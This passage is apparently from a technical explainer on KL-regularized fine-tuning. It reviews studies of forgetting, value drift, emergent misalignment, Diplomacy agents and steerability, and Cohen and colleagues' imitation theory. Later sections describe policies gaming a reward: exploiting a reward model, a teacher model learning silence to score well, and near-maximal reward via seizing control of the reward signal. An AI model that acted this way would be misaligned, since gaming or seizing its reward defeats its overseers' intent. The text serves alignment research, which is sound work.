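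The reference's faults survive in the same way as its norms. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked language models' positions on value-laden questions during training. Supervised training on example answers largely set those positions. Later training on widely used preference data barely moved them, because the preferred and rejected replies expressed similar values. The formula predicts this result when the reward hardly depends on a reply's values. Training on preference data built so that the two replies differed widely in values could override the earlier positions. A designer who dislikes something in the demonstrations therefore has to correct it in the data, the reward or a constraint, as Khalifa and colleagues did for biographies of women.

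### RL's Razor

An ideal policy changes only as much as it must, but a trained network may change in many other ways. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured one kind of unneeded change, catastrophic forgetting, which is the loss of old skills while learning a new task. They trained Qwen 2.5, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot model, to pick up a can.

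For each task, the experiments compared supervised training on correct examples from another model with reinforcement learning on a pass/fail reward, without a KL penalty. Each method was run with different learning rates and other settings to find its best trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old skills. Old skills were measured on six unrelated benchmarks for the language models and on opening and closing drawers for the robot. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old skills almost unchanged, while supervised training reduced them, most sharply for mathematics. Supervised training showed the same trade-off in models of 7 and 14 billion parameters.

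One study used a task small enough to run about 500 times per method to find out what drives forgetting. A small network first learned to recognize items of clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so there were many ways to be fully accurate. The researchers then trained the network further on digits only and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

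Forgetting followed a single curve across training methods when plotted against KL(π_ref‖π) measured on the new task. A quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96, and the same kind of fit had an R² of 0.71 in the language models. The size of the weight change predicted forgetting much less well, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58.

The most direct test used oracle training labels drawn from the filtered distribution, which is the fully correct distribution closest to the original network. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So supervised training doesn't have to cause much forgetting if its target is close to the reference.

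Shenfeld and colleagues also have a theory of why reinforcement learning stays close to the reference even when the objective has no penalty for moving away. With a pass/fail reward, each update in effect selects the model's outputs that pass and fits the model to them. If the set of available policies has a certain convex structure, repeating this leads to the always-passing policy with the smallest KL(π‖π_ref). That policy is also the solution to the imitation-objective form with a pass-rate floor of 100%.

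Neural networks don't have that structure, as the paper acknowledges. In experiments by Kruszewski and colleagues, reinforcement learning without a penalty lost variety that the filtered distribution would have kept. The theory gives more support to the claim that reinforcement learning stays closer to the reference than supervised training on another model's text does, and less to the claim that reinforcement learning makes no unneeded change.

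Two details limit what RL's Razor implies about values. First, its law uses KL(π_ref‖π), which is large when the model drops something the reference used to do. The penalties and floors in most of the work described so far use the reverse, KL(π‖π_ref), which predicted forgetting almost as well in the small task (R² = 0.93). Second, the six benchmarks mostly measure skills such as programming, general knowledge and following instructions, though TruthfulQA tests honesty in a narrow sense, so a model could keep all six scores and still stop asking before it deletes files.

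### Retaining by Doing

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The new tasks were instruction following, general knowledge, and an arithmetic puzzle. Reinforcement learning again caused much less forgetting than supervised training. After supervised training on the puzzle, one Llama model's win rate in a test of ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to zero, while after reinforcement learning it was 42.0%.

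Chen and colleagues attribute the result to on-policy data, meaning outputs that the model being trained has just produced. The KL penalty does not explain it, because removing the penalty made little difference, except for Llama models learning to follow instructions. This small effect is unsurprising, since a penalty as small as theirs (β = 0.05) barely affects the optimal pass rate.

A test of the law from RL's Razor found only a moderate correlation (0.52) between KL(π_ref‖π) and forgetting. Each cell in the table gives the divergence, followed by the average drop on other tasks in percentage points.

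| Model and new task | Trained on its own correct replies | Trained on a larger model's replies | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 39.3, 34.6 | 48.4, 28.9 | 4.1, 0.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 3.0, 14.0 | 9.2, 11.9 | 0.4, 0.5 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 796.7, 25.3 | 1254.7, 24.2 | 70.6, −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 896.1, 19.5 | 846.6, 29.5 | 34.9, 0.9 |

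In every row, reinforcement learning has the smallest divergence and the smallest drop. But a given divergence doesn't correspond to the same drop in every row. Qwen lost 14 points at a divergence of 3.0, while Llama lost nothing at 70.6. A designer therefore can't choose one KL budget that prevents forgetting on every task.

The column for a model's own correct replies seems to conflict with the oracle result. Those replies are samples from the filtered distribution, the kind of target that caused the least forgetting in the digit task, but the trained models did not end up near the closest policy. In this direction of KL, a model can reach a 90% pass rate on any prompt within ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, yet Llama ended at 39.3 on general knowledge. The training set had at most five replies per prompt, so the model probably learned those particular replies instead of the distribution they came from.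 When Chen and colleagues had the model write new replies before each pass through the data, most of the forgetting disappeared.

Their other tasks included two sets of safety tests, which come closer to measuring values than anything in RL's Razor. But the published drops in performance are averages across these tests, mathematics and other skills, so they don't show how well safety behaviour alone was preserved.

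Later work has questioned the explanation. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) studied distillation, in which a model learns to match a teacher's probabilities, and found that on-policy data had no consistent advantage. How much a model forgot depended mostly on the learning rate. With forward KL and a low rate, models learned the task about as well and kept most of their earlier abilities. Chen and colleagues had found that supervised training at a low rate did not reach the same accuracy, but their models learned from example replies, which contain less information than a teacher's probabilities. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) concludes that on-policy reinforcement learning was not enough for robot models, and that using a large pretrained model and training only a small number of added weights also mattered.

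*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for such exceptions. Staying close to the old model on the new task protects old behaviour only if the new prompts resemble the old ones. The paper proves that KL divergence measured on the old task does limit the loss there. To preserve a norm, a designer should therefore measure divergence on prompts where the norm applies, such as requests to delete files, even if the reward doesn't depend on them. This requires keeping the old model and a collection of such prompts.

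*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned chat models on new tasks and found that safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the KL divergence per token grew. Most of its training settings stayed within 0.3 nats per token, which can still add up to 30 nats over a 100-token reply.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. The misalignment appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Where it did, the models usually mastered the task first and became misaligned later. Stopping early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. Of these experiments, this one best supports ending training once the reward is high enough, although early stopping is cruder than searching for the policy that stays closest to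 the reference while meeting a reward floor.

### Keeping human conventions in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and need one another's help to win. In the version used here, players can't talk, so they signal their intentions through moves such as supporting another player's army. An agent that practises only against copies of itself can develop signals that no human understands.

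Jacob and colleagues trained a network to imitate human players, then chose each move by a search that maximized the expected score minus β times the KL divergence from the imitation policy. With β = 0.1, the agent predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation policy did but scored 1.4 times as much against copies of that policy. With β = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty and also predicted human moves better. In chess, a similar search predicted strong amateurs' moves more accurately than pure imitation did (54.3% versus 53.2%) and played much better.

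*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses the same penalty throughout self-play training. Its agents, called Diplodocus, model other players as staying close to human play to varying degrees, but play with a very small penalty themselves. Four agents then played 50 games each against people who didn't know which player was the machine. Equal players would average 14%, and the ranks are out of 43 participants.

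| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a penalty | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a penalty that is sometimes much weaker | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to imitated humans | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so the top three agents are hard to separate, but DORA was clearly worse. Three expert players reviewed anonymized games, and each picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest, the most human-like and the one they would most like to work with. They agreed on little else, and one called Diplodocus-Low exceptional while another called it very weak.

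In one experiment, on-policy training by itself did not preserve the conventions an agent started with. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent that began as a copy of the human imitation policy but had no penalty for departing from it. The agent drifted away from human play as training went on, and it scored 15% in a mixed population of agents, where the Diplodocus agents scored 28% and 29%.

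These results show that a policy can become much stronger while keeping human conventions, but they are weak evidence about values that the reward omits. Cooperating with people requires understanding their signals, so following the conventions already raised the score. A norm that lowered the score, such as never betraying an ally, would be a harder test. All of these agents were also trained with reward as the objective and a penalty for departing from the reference.

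### Lost perspectives and lost steerability

Dierking and colleagues tested what happens when the reward does conflict with some of the reference's values. Their questions were about everyday decisions and had two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side at a time and tested them on new questions.

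The first effect was default collapse. After supervised training on only a small fraction of the data, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, even in areas of life that the training had left out. The tilted distribution predicts the same effect for training on a reward with a weak KL penalty.

The second effect was a loss of steerability. The model became less and less able to answer from the opposing side when explicitly told to. The formula doesn't predict this, because it treats each prompt separately, and the training questions came without such instructions. An ideal policy would have changed only its answers to those questions. But a network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training also changed its answers to prompts that included the instructions.

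Weaker regularization towards the original model made steerability worse after the same number of training steps, so staying close to that model gives steerability some protection even on prompts outside the training set. But steerability fell largely because the models could no longer identify which answer matched the view they had been asked to take. When the researchers briefly trained Llama models with near-zero steerability on questions about which answer expresses which view, steerability rose above 90%, and the models mostly kept their new default. These questions were worded similarly to the steering prompts, which may explain part of the recovery.

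Keeping a default and keeping an ability are thus different goals. A company may want its assistant to favour one answer when the user has given no preference, but it would hardly want the assistant to lose the ability to help someone with different values. A reward for the default answer doesn't measure whether the assistant still has that ability.

### A learned imitator and the people it imitates

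In practice, the reference is a network trained to imitate people, although we have so far treated it as the human behaviour worth keeping. Cohen and colleagues show that a policy can be close to this network without being close to the people it imitates.

The paper's simplest example is a choice between two actions, one of which the people never take. The imitator can't be certain of this, so it gives that action a probability of 1%. The divergence KL(people‖imitator), which supervised training minimizes, is then only 0.01 nats. If the policy is identical to the imitator, KL(policy‖imitator) is zero, but KL(policy‖people) is infinite because the policy sometimes takes an action that the people never take. In general, for any ε > 0, if the imitator and the policy both take that action with probability min(ε, 1)/2, the first two divergences are at most ε and the third is still infinite. Reinforcement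 learning can then make actions that the imitator allowed only out of uncertainty more likely, even within a KL budget.

A theorem extends this to unprecedented situations for an idealized imitator that considers every program that could explain the people's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that predicts the people well, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event happens, then predicts whatever behaviour earns nearly the maximum reward. Both programs fit all data from before the event equally well. If the second is 20 bits longer, the imitator must give it at least 2⁻²⁰ times the weight of the first.

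A policy that switches to near-maximal reward after the event therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about 14 nats in this example, over its whole remaining lifetime. The limit depends on the length of the program needed to describe the reward, the event and one number related to the level of reward. It doesn't depend on how careful the people were or directly on how much data the imitator has seen. More data makes the simplest unprecedented event still to come more complicated to describe, but only extremely slowly. If near-maximal reward is dangerous, for example because the best way to get it is to seize control of the reward signal, a KL budget has to be very tight to prevent the switch.

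No real system computes this imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a language model. Mixtral, an open model, wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. The researchers trained the teacher's side to make the student's replies sound positive, as scored by a separate model, with a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. They had first tried a fixed penalty, but it was either too weak to matter once the teacher had found a good strategy or too strong for the teacher to learn anything.

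With 20 nats of divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns half the maximum score. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because Mixtral itself predicts more silence once a conversation consists of silence. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less reliably. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat teacher's in 89% of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat teacher's in 85%.

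A policy within 10 nats of the reference can make a behaviour certain even if the reference shows it only once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond to a remark like "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. If they are right, the policy was within 10 nats of the imitator but more than 10 nats from the people it was imitating. This inference is plausible, but nobody knows the true frequency. The experiment also doesn't confirm the whole theory. In the theorem, the strategy is simple because it maximizes the reward, but the teacher's strategy was simple for another reason.

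### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference, an imitator that keeps a set of explanations of the people's behaviour that are still plausible given the data. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these explanations assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

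Suppose one explanation gives three actions probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0%, and another gives 50%, 30% and 20%. The imitator takes the first action 50% of the time and the second 30% of the time. It never takes the third, and it asks for help the other 20% of the time.

If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. Every log-ratio log(π/π_ref) is then at least as large as it would be with the people themselves as the reference, so

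KL(policy‖people) ≤ KL(policy‖imitator)

Any budget that holds for the imitator then also holds for the people, and an action that the people never take keeps a probability of zero. A designer can raise the probability that the set contains the true explanation as high as they like by including less likely explanations, but the imitator then asks for help more often. Its requests become rarer over time, in the sense that the sum of their cubed probabilities stays finite.

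The method isn't practical yet. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for language, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend approximating it with several networks when a mistake could be catastrophic. The method also needs people on hand to answer, and it may keep a capable system from finding good actions that no person would take.

### Whether making imitation the objective escapes the problem

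Swapping the objective and the constraint doesn't change the reference. If the reference is an ordinary imitator, a floor on reward gives the same tilted distribution as the matching budget on divergence, and amplifies the same errors. The theorem also applies to floors. For any reward level below the maximum, some policy within the divergence limit exceeds it, so a floor near the maximum can select behaviour that no person would show.

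A modest floor still does less damage than a generous budget. In the earlier example, the reference wrote 50% poor replies, 49.9% good ones and 0.1% that exploit the reward model. Suppose half of people's replies are good and none are exploits, so the 0.1% is the imitator's error.

| Measure of fidelity | Setting | Good replies | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(policy‖imitator) | Budget of 1.76 nats | 66% | 30% |
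| KL(policy‖imitator) | Floor of 0.9 | 80% | 3.5% |
| KL(people‖policy) | Floor of 0.9 | 52.5% | 12.5% |
| KL(policy‖people) | Floor of 0.9 | 90% | 0% |

Training with the floor leaves fewer exploits than training with the budget because it stops at 0.9 instead of using up a fixed amount of divergence. But it still leaves far more exploits than the imitator produced.

The third row uses no learned imitator. The designer instead maximizes the log-probability of the demonstrations, subject to the floor, which minimizes KL(people‖policy). The resulting policy produces more exploits than the one in the second row, even with unlimited data. This direction of KL penalizes the policy for neglecting what people do, but it penalizes adding something they never do only to the extent that this lowers the probability of the rest. Since an exploit scores 3, a few exploits let the policy meet the floor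 while keeping many of the poor replies that people write.

Only the last row keeps exploits at zero. But to compute KL(policy‖people), the designer needs the people's probability for every output the policy might produce, including outputs that appear in no demonstration. Estimating those probabilities requires an imitator, which brings back the original problem.

The imitator that asks for help would solve this problem under either form. It gives exploits zero probability as long as the true explanation is in its set, so a floor of 0.9 gives the result in the last row. A floor of 2 would be impossible to meet because no human reply scores above 1, and the designer would discover this during training. With the ordinary imitator, training would meet the floor of 2 by producing exploits.
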